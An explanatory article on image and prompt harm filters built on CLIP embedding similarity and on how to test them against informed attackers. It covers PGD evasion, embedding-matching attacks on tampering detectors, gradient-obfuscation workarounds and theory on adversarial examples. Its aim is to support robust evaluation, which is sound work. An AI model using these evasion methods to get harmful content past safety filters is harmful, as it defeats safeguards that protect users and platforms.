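# Harm detectors based on embedding similarity and attackers who know how they work

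## How a harm detector based on embedding similarity works

Operators of websites, image generators and chatbots use harm detectors to find content they do not want to host or produce, such as pornography, gore or threats with weapons. A similarity filter is a harm detector that uses a neural network to turn each incoming image or text into a list of numbers. It then measures how close that list is to stored lists that represent harmful concepts or known examples of harm, and blocks the input if the match is too close. Such filters are cheap and quick to set up. Their main component is often a network that anyone can download and study, so it matters whether they stop people who know how they work or only people who haven't thought about it.

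### Encoders, embeddings and CLIP

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. An embedding typically contains several hundred numbers and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The information lies in the arrow's direction relative to other arrows, and the individual numbers rarely mean anything by themselves. Training adjusts the encoder until inputs with related content get arrows that point in similar directions. Two photographs of a dog on a beach should therefore get similar arrows even if almost none of their pixels match.

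The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. Dividing by the lengths of both arrows makes the score depend only on direction. Embeddings that point the same way score 1, perpendicular ones score 0 and opposite ones score −1.

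Comparing a picture with a word requires an image encoder and a text encoder whose embeddings share one space. CLIP, from OpenAI, is a family of such encoder pairs. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, using 500,000 search queries to cover a wide range of subjects. They then trained both encoders together to match images with their texts. Each training step computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text in a batch of N image–text pairs, then adjusts the encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. Each batch contained 32,768 pairs, which gave more than a billion pairings per step.

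After training, a photograph of a knife and the words "a photo of a knife" have similar embeddings, so the model can be used as a classifier. One embeds the image and the name of each class, then picks the class whose embedding is most similar to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples for the task. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, Radford and colleagues matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 classifier without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. A harm filter can work the same way, with kinds of harmful content as the classes.

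### From similarity to a decision

The most direct design compares an image with words. The operator types a phrase for each unwanted concept, and the text encoder turns the phrases into embeddings c₁, c₂ and so on, once and in advance. When an image x arrives, the image encoder f computes its embedding, and the filter takes the cosine similarity with every stored concept. Each concept has a threshold t, and the rule is:

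block x if cos(f(x), cᵢ) > tᵢ for any i

The detector flags content whose embedding is close enough to one in its library of harmful concepts and passes everything else. The safety checker released with the image generator Stable Diffusion works this way. The library can be as small as one entry. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) uses only CLIP's embedding of the word "nudity" to keep nudity out of generated pictures. To keep out a copyrighted character, the one entry is the character's name.

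Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs*, built a more elaborate version, SafeCLIP. (The similarly named Safe-CLIP is something else, a retrained CLIP.) SafeCLIP protects vision-language models, the models behind chatbots that accept pictures as well as text. Many of these already contain CLIP's image encoder, which computes a summary embedding of the whole picture that the rest of the model never uses. SafeCLIP takes this leftover embedding and compares it with five phrases for each of eight categories: pornography, blood, guns, knives, insulting gestures, alcohol, cigarettes and a neutral class with phrases for ordinary, safe images. It multiplies the similarities s by 100 and applies a softmax, a function that turns competing scores into shares that add up to one:

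p(c) = exp(100 · s_c) / Σ exp(100 · s_k), with the sum over all eight categories k

The filter does this five times, each time with one phrase per category, and averages the results. If any harmful category's average share is above 0.6, the filter flags the image and inserts, before the user's request, an instruction telling the model to refuse if the image is harmful.

Because of the neutral class, a picture can pass the threshold with a low similarity to the knife phrases, as long as its similarity to the harmless phrases is lower still. The factor of 100 makes the required lead very small. If knife and neutral were the only categories in contention, knife would pass the 0.6 threshold with a lead of ln(1.5)/100, or about 0.004, in cosine similarity.

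A filter can also compare images with other images instead of with text. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, stored the embeddings of 500 neutral, 500 pornographic and 500 suggestive images, using the suggestive ones as a buffer class for doubtful cases. Their filter computes the cosine similarity between a new image and all 1,500 stored images and assigns the label of the closest one, so it needs no threshold. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, the filter labelled 91.6% of pornographic test images correctly, most of the rest as suggestive, and 0.2% as neutral. It labelled 4.0% of neutral images as pornographic.

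An operator with many labelled examples can instead train a small classifier, or head, on top of the encoder. The encoder stays frozen, meaning its weights do not change. The simplest head has a list of weights w and a constant b, and it blocks the image if w · f(x) + b exceeds a threshold. The product w · f(x) is the same kind of sum as the numerator of the cosine formula, so this head also compares the image with a direction in the embedding space, but it learns that direction from training examples instead of taking it from a typed phrase.

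LAION, an organisation that publishes large collections of links to web images for training AI models, uses a detector of this type to find sexual content. The detector is a shallow classifier that takes CLIP embeddings as input and was trained on 240,000 samples. LAION used it to remove 176 million images, about 3% of its LAION-5B collection. In a test by Croce and colleagues, it classified 98.2% of safe images and 99.6% of unsafe images correctly. Their own nearest-neighbour filter, without the buffer class, classified 95.4% and 99.4% correctly with less than one hundredth as many labelled images.

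Zhao and colleagues also trained a head on the embedding that SafeCLIP uses, which allows a fair comparison with typed phrases. Average accuracy over the eight categories was 88.7% for the head and 86.4% for the phrases. The head did far better on blood (98.2% against 76.9%), but the phrases did better on alcohol (97.9% against 87.7%).

### A worked example

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each embedding has only three numbers and that the threshold is 0.85. The phrase "a gun" has the embedding (2, 1, 2), whose length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. A photograph of a man aiming a pistol has the embedding (6, 2, 3), whose length is 7. Its similarity to the phrase is (12 + 2 + 6) / (3 × 7) = 20/21, or about 0.95, so the filter blocks it. A photograph of a picnic has the embedding (−2, 6, 3), also of length 7. Its similarity to the phrase is (−4 + 6 + 6) / 21 = 8/21, or about 0.38, so the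 filter allows it.

Two more pictures are harder to classify. A cordless drill, which looks rather like a pistol, has the embedding (1, 2, 2) and a similarity of 8/9, or 0.89. A rifle half hidden in a cluttered garage has the embedding (2, 6, 3) and a similarity of 16/21, or 0.76. The table shows the outcome at three thresholds. A miss is harmful content that the filter lets through, and a false alarm is harmless content that it blocks.

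| Image | Similarity to "a gun" | Threshold 0.92 | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man aiming a pistol | 0.95 | block | block | block |
| Cordless drill | 0.89 | pass | block (false alarm) | block (false alarm) |
| Rifle in a cluttered garage | 0.76 | pass (miss) | pass (miss) | block |
| Picnic | 0.38 | pass | pass | pass |

Raising the threshold to 0.92 stops the detector from flagging the drill, but it still misses the rifle. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 catches the rifle but still flags the drill. No threshold classifies all four correctly, because the harmless drill scores higher than the harmful rifle.

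Real filters have the same problem. In *GuardAlign*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) plotted CLIP similarity scores for SPA-VL, a safety test with complex pictures, and found that safe and unsafe images had overlapping scores. They attribute this to using one embedding for the whole picture, which mixes the dangerous object with its background. GuardAlign therefore cuts the image into patches and compares them with several wordings of each unsafe category. It uses optimal transport, a method that matches one set of points to another with the smallest total distance, and defines the distance between a patch and a phrase as 1 minus their cosine similarity. It then blacks out the patches that match too closely before the picture reaches the chatbot.

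Real scores are also lower and closer together than those in the table. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured an average similarity of only about 0.25 between ordinary captions and the pictures Stable Diffusion generated from them.

### Why operators choose these filters

One reason to use a detector based on embedding similarity is speed. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, SafeCLIP added 7.2% to the response time for harmless pictures, and the comparison took about a third of a millisecond. LlavaGuard, a separate vision-language model trained to judge the safety of images, increased response time by as much as 500%.

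The method is also flexible. A conventional classifier can detect only the categories in its training data. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator cannot repurpose a detector of sexual images to find political extremism or self-harm. With CLIP, an operator can add a concept by typing a phrase, without labelled pictures. The operator does have to choose the phrases with some care. SafeCLIP's average accuracy was 76.4% with one phrase per category, 86.4% with five and 81.1% with ten.

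Without protection, the chatbot LLaVA-1.5 described nearly every harmful picture it received. With SafeCLIP, it avoided a harmful answer for 66.9% of them, with false alarms on 3.2% of harmless pictures. That was better than the competing methods in the same test, but a third of the harmful pictures still got through, some because the filter did not recognise them and some presumably because the chatbot did not follow the instruction to refuse. The success rate measures protection against casual misuse, because Zhao and colleagues concentrated on toxic images "without modification". They list this as a limitation and leave deliberately altered images to future research.

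Embedding similarity also works less well when a violation depends on context. In *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) tested a SafeCLIP-style method, which used the similarity between an image and the text of a regulation as a signal for a larger vision-language model. Its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 100 and falls with both misses and false alarms, was 81.6 on food safety and 84.2 on construction safety, where violations tend to be visible objects and arrangements. It scored only 53.5 on a social media platform's rules and 55.2 on advertising rules. The vision-language model alone, with the rules in its prompt, scored 26.6 on the platform rules and 57.1 on advertising. The best method in the study, which breaks each rule into small visual checks, scored 69.0 on the platform rules and 74.9 on advertising.

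Disciplined Diffusion tries to improve on single comparisons, and it checks the prompts given to an image generator rather than images. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to move the CLIP text embeddings of harmful and harmless prompts further apart. The system passes each prompt's embedding through this network, finds the 11 nearest harmful and 11 nearest harmless prompts in its store, and condenses the similarities into one number for each group. A second small network turns the two numbers into a safety score. If the score is low, the system still generates the image but blurs the region that contributes most to the harmful match.

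Using a larger neighbourhood can prevent false positives. In the paper's example, an innocent prompt had an explicit concept as its nearest neighbour, merely because of the prompt's verb. A filter that looked only at the closest match would have blocked the prompt, but scoring it over 11 neighbours let it through unaltered. Adding new concepts still takes little work, since the operator only has to encode them and add them to the store.

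Zhang and colleagues also expect their design to resist attack. They argue that an attacker can push one similarity below a threshold more easily than imitate a whole population of harmless prompts. The argument is plausible, but their evidence is indirect because they tested the system on unsafe and adversarial prompts that earlier researchers had released, none of which were written with this system in mind. Even so, between 14% and 20% of the prompts produced a harmful picture at the default setting. The pictures were classified as harmful by the Stable Diffusion safety checker, which is itself a similarity filter.

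### What an attacker wants and knows

An attacker can try to cause a miss, so that the filter lets harmful content through, or a false alarm, so that it blocks something harmless. A false alarm might suit someone who wants a rival's pictures to disappear. Croce and colleagues tested both and consider the miss more relevant in practice. In the terminology of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, both are integrity violations, because the attacker makes the system produce the predictions he or she wants. Doing this by altering the input to a finished system is called evasion.

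NIST distinguishes three levels of knowledge:

- With full knowledge (white-box), the attacker has the whole system. For a similarity filter this means the encoder, the stored embeddings or the trained head, and the thresholds. Such an attacker can calculate how a change to each pixel would move the score. NIST includes adaptive attacks here, those that take account of the particular defence in place.
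- With partial knowledge (grey-box), the attacker has some of the parts. NIST mentions the case in which the attacker knows how the system turns inputs into features but lacks other details.
- With no knowledge (black-box), the attacker can at most submit inputs and look at the answers.

White-box attacks assume the attacker knows a great deal, and NIST justifies studying them as a test against the worst case. Partial knowledge is probably the most natural assumption for similarity filters. Training an encoder on hundreds of millions of images is expensive, so operators tend to use a public one and keep only their stored examples private. Croce and colleagues modelled this situation, with an attacker who has the encoder but has never seen the stored images, and they call it realistic. Even a black-box attacker can learn from a plain refusal which side of the boundary an input fell on, and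 can keep adjusting until something passes. Zhang and colleagues chose to blur pictures instead of refusing them, partly to withhold that signal.

Experiments usually also limit how much the attacker may change. This limit is the perturbation budget. For images it is most often a cap, written ε (epsilon), on the change δ to any single pixel value:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Croce and colleagues used ε = 8/255 in their tests of filters for sexual images. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, so each value could change by at most 8, about 3% of the range, which a viewer would hardly notice.

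The cap makes experiments comparable, but its link to real evasion is weak. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would need a change that nobody can see, and found no convincing case. They also noted that the cap measures visibility badly. People can't notice a picture shifting sideways by one pixel, but for most images the shift counts as a large perturbation.

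The real attackers they give as examples have other constraints. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector can crop the picture or put a wide border around it, because the audience will tolerate that. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a former partner must keep the victim recognisable but doesn't need to hide that the pictures have been changed. A troll who wants to get any objectionable image onto a platform has even more freedom and can choose a different picture or make one from scratch.

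All of these people need the content to still work on a human viewer. An evader gains nothing by distorting a violent photograph until nobody can tell what it shows, even if it gets past the filter. Any visible change short of that is acceptable. A filter that fails within a budget of 8/255 therefore has a real weakness, but one that withstands every change of that size may still fail against a crop, a border or a different photograph of the same thing.

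## How a detector is tested against an attacker who knows it

The simplest way to test a harm detector is to run it on a fixed collection of harmful inputs and count the misses. SafeCLIP and Disciplined Diffusion were tested this way. The count is a poor measure of how well the detector handles inputs chosen by someone who has studied it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, but an attacker can search for inputs that make it fail and needs to find only one.

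Security researchers expect the designer of a defence to test it with adaptive attacks, the kind an informed opponent would use. This practice, called adaptive evaluation, became standard in machine learning between 2017 and 2020, mainly because a few researchers kept breaking defences that had passed weaker tests.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The idea that a defence should still work when an attacker knows its design comes from military cryptography. In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for an army's cipher system. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without harm. By the system he meant the tables, code books and machines, not the key, which the correspondents can change when they like. He argued that even if no one is corrupt, the enemy may capture the system in any engagement if many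 officers carry it into battle. He also mentioned a Spaniard who stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet during the Peninsular War and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning. A tester should assume that the attacker knows the whole defence except for any secret that works like a key. Such a secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input meet both conditions. A single random vector added to every output fails the second, because anyone who knows what the output would be without the vector can subtract that from the actual output to find the vector.

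A similarity filter has little that could serve as a secret key. An attacker can obtain a public encoder, and the operator cannot easily replace it. The operator can more easily change the stored embeddings and thresholds, but an attacker can learn about them from the filter's outputs.

### Projected gradient descent

An attacker who has the encoder can calculate what to change instead of guessing. The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train more resistant ones. The attacker first needs an objective L, a number that rises as the attack gets closer to success. Against a filter with one stored concept c, an obvious choice is L(x) = −cos(f(x), c), because the image passes once its similarity to the concept is low enough. The attack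 then has five steps:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the perturbation budget.
2. Compute the gradient of L, which gives, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower L and how steeply.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises L.
4. Clip the result, so that any value more than ε away from the original returns to the limit.
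5. Repeat from step 2 until L stops rising.

In symbols, one round is:

x_{t+1} = clip_ε( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)) )

Suppose a pixel value starts at 120, the cap ε is 8 and the step α is 2. If the gradient is positive at every step, the value rises to 122, 124, 126 and 128 and then stays there, because 130 would exceed the cap. A neighbouring value with a negative gradient might fall from 90 to 82. Neither change does much alone, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values, and their small effects on the embedding add up.

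PGD may not find the worst image the budget allows, because the objective can have many separate peaks and PGD climbs whichever is nearest. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final values of the objective were close together, without outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack that relies only on gradients would do much better. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD withstands a large class of attacks, provided that its gradients are informative.

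### Fooling two detectors at once

A worried operator may add a second network that looks for traces of tampering. Researchers call an input that someone has altered to fool a network an adversarial example, and many published defences try to detect such inputs and reject them. The attacker then has two obstacles, and the objective needs a term for each:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ_D(x′))

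Here x′ is the altered image, and the first term keeps it close to the original x. The term ℓ is low when the main network produces the output the attacker wants. The term ℓ_D is zero when the tampering detector accepts the image and positive when it doesn't. The constant c balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used this form against one detector. For some others, they merged the classifier and the detector into a single function with an extra class, "adversarial", and attacked it as they would an ordinary classifier.

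Adding terms makes the attack harder to get right, because progress on one can undo progress on another. An attacker can instead make the altered input imitate an ordinary one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, did this to a detector that added random noise to an image and looked for abnormal changes in the classifier's scores. They picked an unaltered image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖², where z is the list of class scores from the network's last layer. When the scores match, the detector has little to distinguish the altered image from an ordinary one. The attack cut the detection rate from the 71.4% reported by the detector's designers to 17%, and to zero when Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the objective over many samples of noise.

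The same attack can be used against similarity filters almost unchanged. The attacker moves an image's whole embedding towards that of a chosen harmless picture, rather than only moving it away from the stored harmful concepts. But Tramèr and colleagues expect matching to work less well on networks that have had adversarial training, which means training on attacked images.

### Thirty-two defences and why their first tests failed

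Carlini and Wagner tested ten tampering detectors from seven papers, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. All ten failed against an attacker who knew how they worked. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Even against an attacker who was unaware of them, six were much weaker than their designers had believed.

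The designers had relied on weak attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method, which changes an image in a single large step. One detector caught 99% of the images from such attacks. When Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack that refines the altered image over many rounds, the best version they could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of untouched images. Easy data had also misled some designers. One detector worked on the digits only because the borders of those pictures are almost always pure black, and standard attacks had left faint marks there.

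One of the ten closely resembles a similarity filter. It compares an image's features, taken from the last hidden layer of a network, with those of stored training images, and rejects the image if they are too far apart. Carlini and Wagner describe it as effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier. It was useless on the small photographs, where it scored 80% of the altered images as more typical than the originals. On the digits, it raised the average change the attack needed from 2.05 to 3.81 in Euclidean distance, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. Hiding the stored images from the attacker did not help. When Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the training images and the attacker only the other 5%, the attack still succeeded with changes of the same size.

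One attack in the study failed at first because of a flaw in the attack itself. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked a detector that randomly switches off parts of the network, it still caught 60% of the altered images. They found that the attack's objective was badly scaled, rewrote it, and succeeded 98% of the time. A designer who had stopped after the first attempt could have published 60% as the detection rate. Even so, this was the best of the ten defences, because attacking it on the photographs took a change about five times as large as attacking an undefended network, although the change was still invisible.

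By 2018 more designers were testing with PGD and similar attacks, and some new defences appeared to withstand them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine such defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which were claimed to be robust to an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design deprived the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the harmful inputs. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

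They found three ways in which this happens, each with its own remedy:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because the defence includes a step with no usable slope, such as rounding or JPEG compression. The attacker runs the real step when computing the output, but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step barely alters the image, it is often enough to pretend that it does nothing.
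- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence is random. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs. One defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". With averaging, the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence passes the image through a network again and again, so that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem to avoid the loop or approximates its gradient. PixelDefend, which used such a loop to clean images, went from a reported 46% to 9%.

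The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy their designers had reported. With the method of Mądry and colleagues, the network still classified 47% of the small photographs correctly at a cap of about 8/255. Combining adversarial training with one of the obfuscating defences gave a worse result than adversarial training alone. The designers of the combination reported 80% accuracy, but the new attack reduced it to 30%. They had trained the network on attacks that were too weak to make it much more robust.

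Two years later nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results. The attacks required no new mathematics. Some designers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. Others had written objectives that did not measure whether the attack succeeded. In one case the attacker needed only a single detector to accept the input, but the designers' attack wasted its budget on getting all of them to accept it. Correcting the objective reduced robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly after the attack, from 30% to 11%. Another team had combined four terms in one objective, and its PGD code lacked the sign operation in the formula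 above. A simpler attack reduced that defence's accuracy to zero.

A defence counted as circumvented may still partly work. A second version of the single-detector defence kept 37% of the 55% its designers had reported. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the count is not a failure rate for defences in general. Most were classifiers of small images under a pixel cap, so the 32 results are better evidence about how to test a similarity filter than about how well one would score. Newer systems have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve recent defences for language models, most with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

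### Checks that expose a weak test

A low success rate can mean a strong defence or a poor attack. Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues recommend several checks that help to tell the two apart:

- Robust accuracy must reach zero when the budget is large enough. With a cap of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey rectangle, which leaves any filter guessing. With no cap at all, the attacker can replace a violent photograph with a picnic. If the filter still seems to catch some images at that point, the attack has a fault.
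- More steps must not change the result much. The tester doubles the number of steps and sees whether more images get through. At a cap of 8/255, attacks with full knowledge usually settle within 100 to 1,000 steps. The designers of one of the thirteen defences had stopped at 20 to 40.
- An attack without gradients must not beat one with them, since the second attacker has all the information of the first and more. If random search, repeated queries or images built on another model do better, the gradients are probably misleading. This sign was already present in the original results for the defence that fell from 80% to 30%. Images made on a different model had lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full knowledge had managed only 80%.
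- An attack designed for the defence should clearly beat one that ignores it. When the two give nearly the same result, the designers have probably not adapted the attack properly.

Passing these checks proves little by itself. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check on their list. Tramèr and colleagues add that no fixed attack program can replace studying each defence, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

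A test of a similarity filter should also report the false alarm rate, because an operator can make almost any filter look robust by lowering its threshold until it blocks most inputs. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting, at a minimum, the share of attacks that a detector catches when it wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary inputs.

### Counting the worst case for each input

Testers usually run several attacks, and how they combine the results can change the verdict. Suppose a tester has 100 harmful images, and the filter blocks all of them when they are unaltered. The tester tries a single-step attack and two versions of PGD with different objectives. The numbers below are invented.

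| Number of images | Single step | PGD, first objective | PGD, second objective | Best attack for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 15 | block | pass | pass | pass |
| 15 | block | pass | block | pass |
| 30 | block | block | pass | pass |
| 30 | block | block | block | block |
| Share still blocked | 90% | 60% | 45% | 30% |

The average over the three attacks is 65%, which overstates how well the filter protects. Adding three more weak attacks that get only the same 10 images through would raise the average to 77.5%, although the filter would be no safer. Reporting only the strongest single attack gives 45%, which is still too high because a real attacker can use a different method for each image. Someone with a particular photograph will try all three and post whichever version passes, so the filter reliably stops only the 30 images it blocks under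 all three attacks.

The correct figure takes the worst case for each image first and averages afterwards. If s(a, x) is 1 when the filter still blocks image x after attack a, and 0 when the image passes, then:

robust accuracy = average over x of [ minimum over a of s(a, x) ]

Even this figure is only an upper limit on the true robustness, because somebody may yet think of a fourth attack.

### Whether full knowledge is a fair assumption

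Few people who post forbidden pictures have the filter's code, so a test that gives the attacker full access can seem irrelevant. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) draw on a study with full access to deployed systems that had millions of users. They share the doubts of Gilmer and colleagues about tiny pixel changes, and add that most real attackers cannot make such changes to a model's input. Cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. In their view, security mostly consists of making attacks difficult enough that they are no longer worth the trouble. Even attackers who knew a system thoroughly seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so an operator benefits from cutting off a user after several suspicious inputs, but robust accuracy does not measure that benefit.

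Their point about pixels applies better to cameras than to upload filters, since anyone who uploads a file controls every pixel in it. The point about cost is harder to dismiss, since only observation can show whether real evaders calculate gradients at all. A test against a fully informed attacker measures the protection that remains once secrecy has failed, not how many harmful pictures will get through next month. Carlini and colleagues note that a filter that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one who knows less, but a filter tested only against uninformed attackers may have worked only because they lacked information.

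Kerckhoffs answered a similar argument from some authorities, who thought a cipher good enough if the enemy needed three or four hours to break it, because by then most orders would be out of date. He replied that the enemy does this work only once and can then read every later message in the same key immediately. An attack on a public encoder can spread in a similar way, because one skilled person can turn it into a program that others can run without understanding it. The operator's secrets then protect the detector only for about as long as it takes to work them out, unless the operator can change them faster than that.

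## What theory says about the limits of similarity filters

Projected gradient descent worked against networks with very different designs, often with changes too small to see. Much of the explanation is arithmetic and applies to any detector that computes a smooth score from very many pixel values, including image similarity filters.

### Why tiny changes can move a similarity score

Let s(x) be the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and one stored concept, and let g be its gradient, with one entry for each of the image's d pixel values. For a small change δ,

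s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_d δ_d

This is the linear, or first-order, approximation. An attacker who wants to lower the score, and who may change each value by at most ε, can choose every δᵢ separately: minus ε where the gradient is positive, plus ε where it is negative. Each term then lowers the score by ε|gᵢ|, so the largest possible drop is

ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|)

Random noise of the same size adds or subtracts ε at each pixel value by the toss of a coin. Its contributions mostly cancel, and the typical change in the score is only

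ε · √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d²)

which is ε times the Euclidean length of the gradient.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1 and can change by at most 8/255, and every gradient entry has the same size, 0.00002. The attacker can then move the score by 8/255 × 150,528 × 0.00002, or about 0.094. Random noise of the same size typically moves it by 8/255 × √150,528 × 0.00002, or about 0.00024. The attacker's effect is larger by a factor of √150,528, or about 388.

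The gradient value is invented, but the margins in real filters are small enough for such a difference to matter. A lead of about 0.004 can decide how SafeCLIP classifies an input. A change of 0.094 is more than twenty times that lead, while the noise would alter the lead by about 6%. A filter can therefore look stable in a test with random noise and still fail against an attacker who has the gradient.

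The ratio is at most the square root of d, which it reaches only when all gradient entries are equal in size. If a few pixel values account for most of the gradient, the attacker's advantage is smaller. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in many standard networks the sum of absolute gradient entries grows with the square root of d, so larger images are easier to attack. The proof covers networks at the start of training, when their weights are random, and training can change the gradients.

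The linear approximation also ignores how the gradient changes as the image changes. The true effect can therefore be larger or smaller than the first gradient predicts, which is why PGD recomputes the gradient at every step. The approximation ignores the limits on pixel values too, since a black pixel cannot get darker. Because the score function is curved, the effects of noise do not average out to zero, so heavy noise can lower a score by much more than the formula predicts. If a defence obfuscates its gradients, the formula may predict almost no change even though a damaging one exists. The only way to know how closely a real encoder follows the estimate is to measure it.

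### Whether such changes are unavoidable

Several researchers have asked whether a better network could avoid adversarial examples or whether geometry makes them unavoidable for every classifier. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task simple enough for exact answers. The data are random points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere a point is on. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. PGD, restricted to points on the sphere, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

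They then proved that this happens to any classifier that makes some errors on the sphere. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With 1% errors the distance is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528. The reason is that almost the whole surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Even if all the errors sit together in a cap around one pole, a cap that holds 1% of the surface has to reach nearly to the equator, where most other points are.

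The theorem does not make errors inevitable. One network in the study, whose structure suited the task, learned to separate the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. The theorem also assumes that data is spread evenly over a sphere, which is far from true of natural images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data, with an average distance to the nearest error of 6.59. For a real network with 0.7% errors, the average was 1.3. Geometry and the error rate alone therefore cannot explain why that network is so fragile, and another network could be much more robust with the same error rate.

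Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that needs no assumption about errors. Their images fill a cube in which every pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Take any classifier, and any class to which it assigns at most half of the cube. In a two-way filter this is probably the harmful class, since most of the cube is meaningless static. A random image from that class is then either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance ε of an image with a different label, with probability at least

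1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class, relative to an even spread over the cube. If the class is spread evenly, U is 1, and the probability is above 99.9% at ε = 1, a small distance in a cube whose diagonal is 388.

The guarantee depends heavily on U. If images of one class use only half of the range of each pixel value, U is 2 to the power of 150,528, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 129, a third of the diagonal. A change of 8/255 to every pixel value has a length of only 12.2. Natural images are much more concentrated than in this example, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. The formula is the same for changes with a per-pixel cap, with ε as the cap, and at 8/255 the bound is negative even when U is 1. Shafahi and colleagues show that this weakness is mostly real rather than a defect of their proof.

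Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether size alone makes images vulnerable. They enlarged handwritten digits by copying each pixel into a block, and proved that the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the enlargement. Ordinary networks still became easier to fool on the larger digits, so the cause was their training. Small photographs were much more vulnerable than digits with about the same number of pixels, even after adversarial training, which suggests that the variety of the images matters more than their size. They conclude that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an "ill-posed" question, because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance, and nobody knows the true distribution of natural images.

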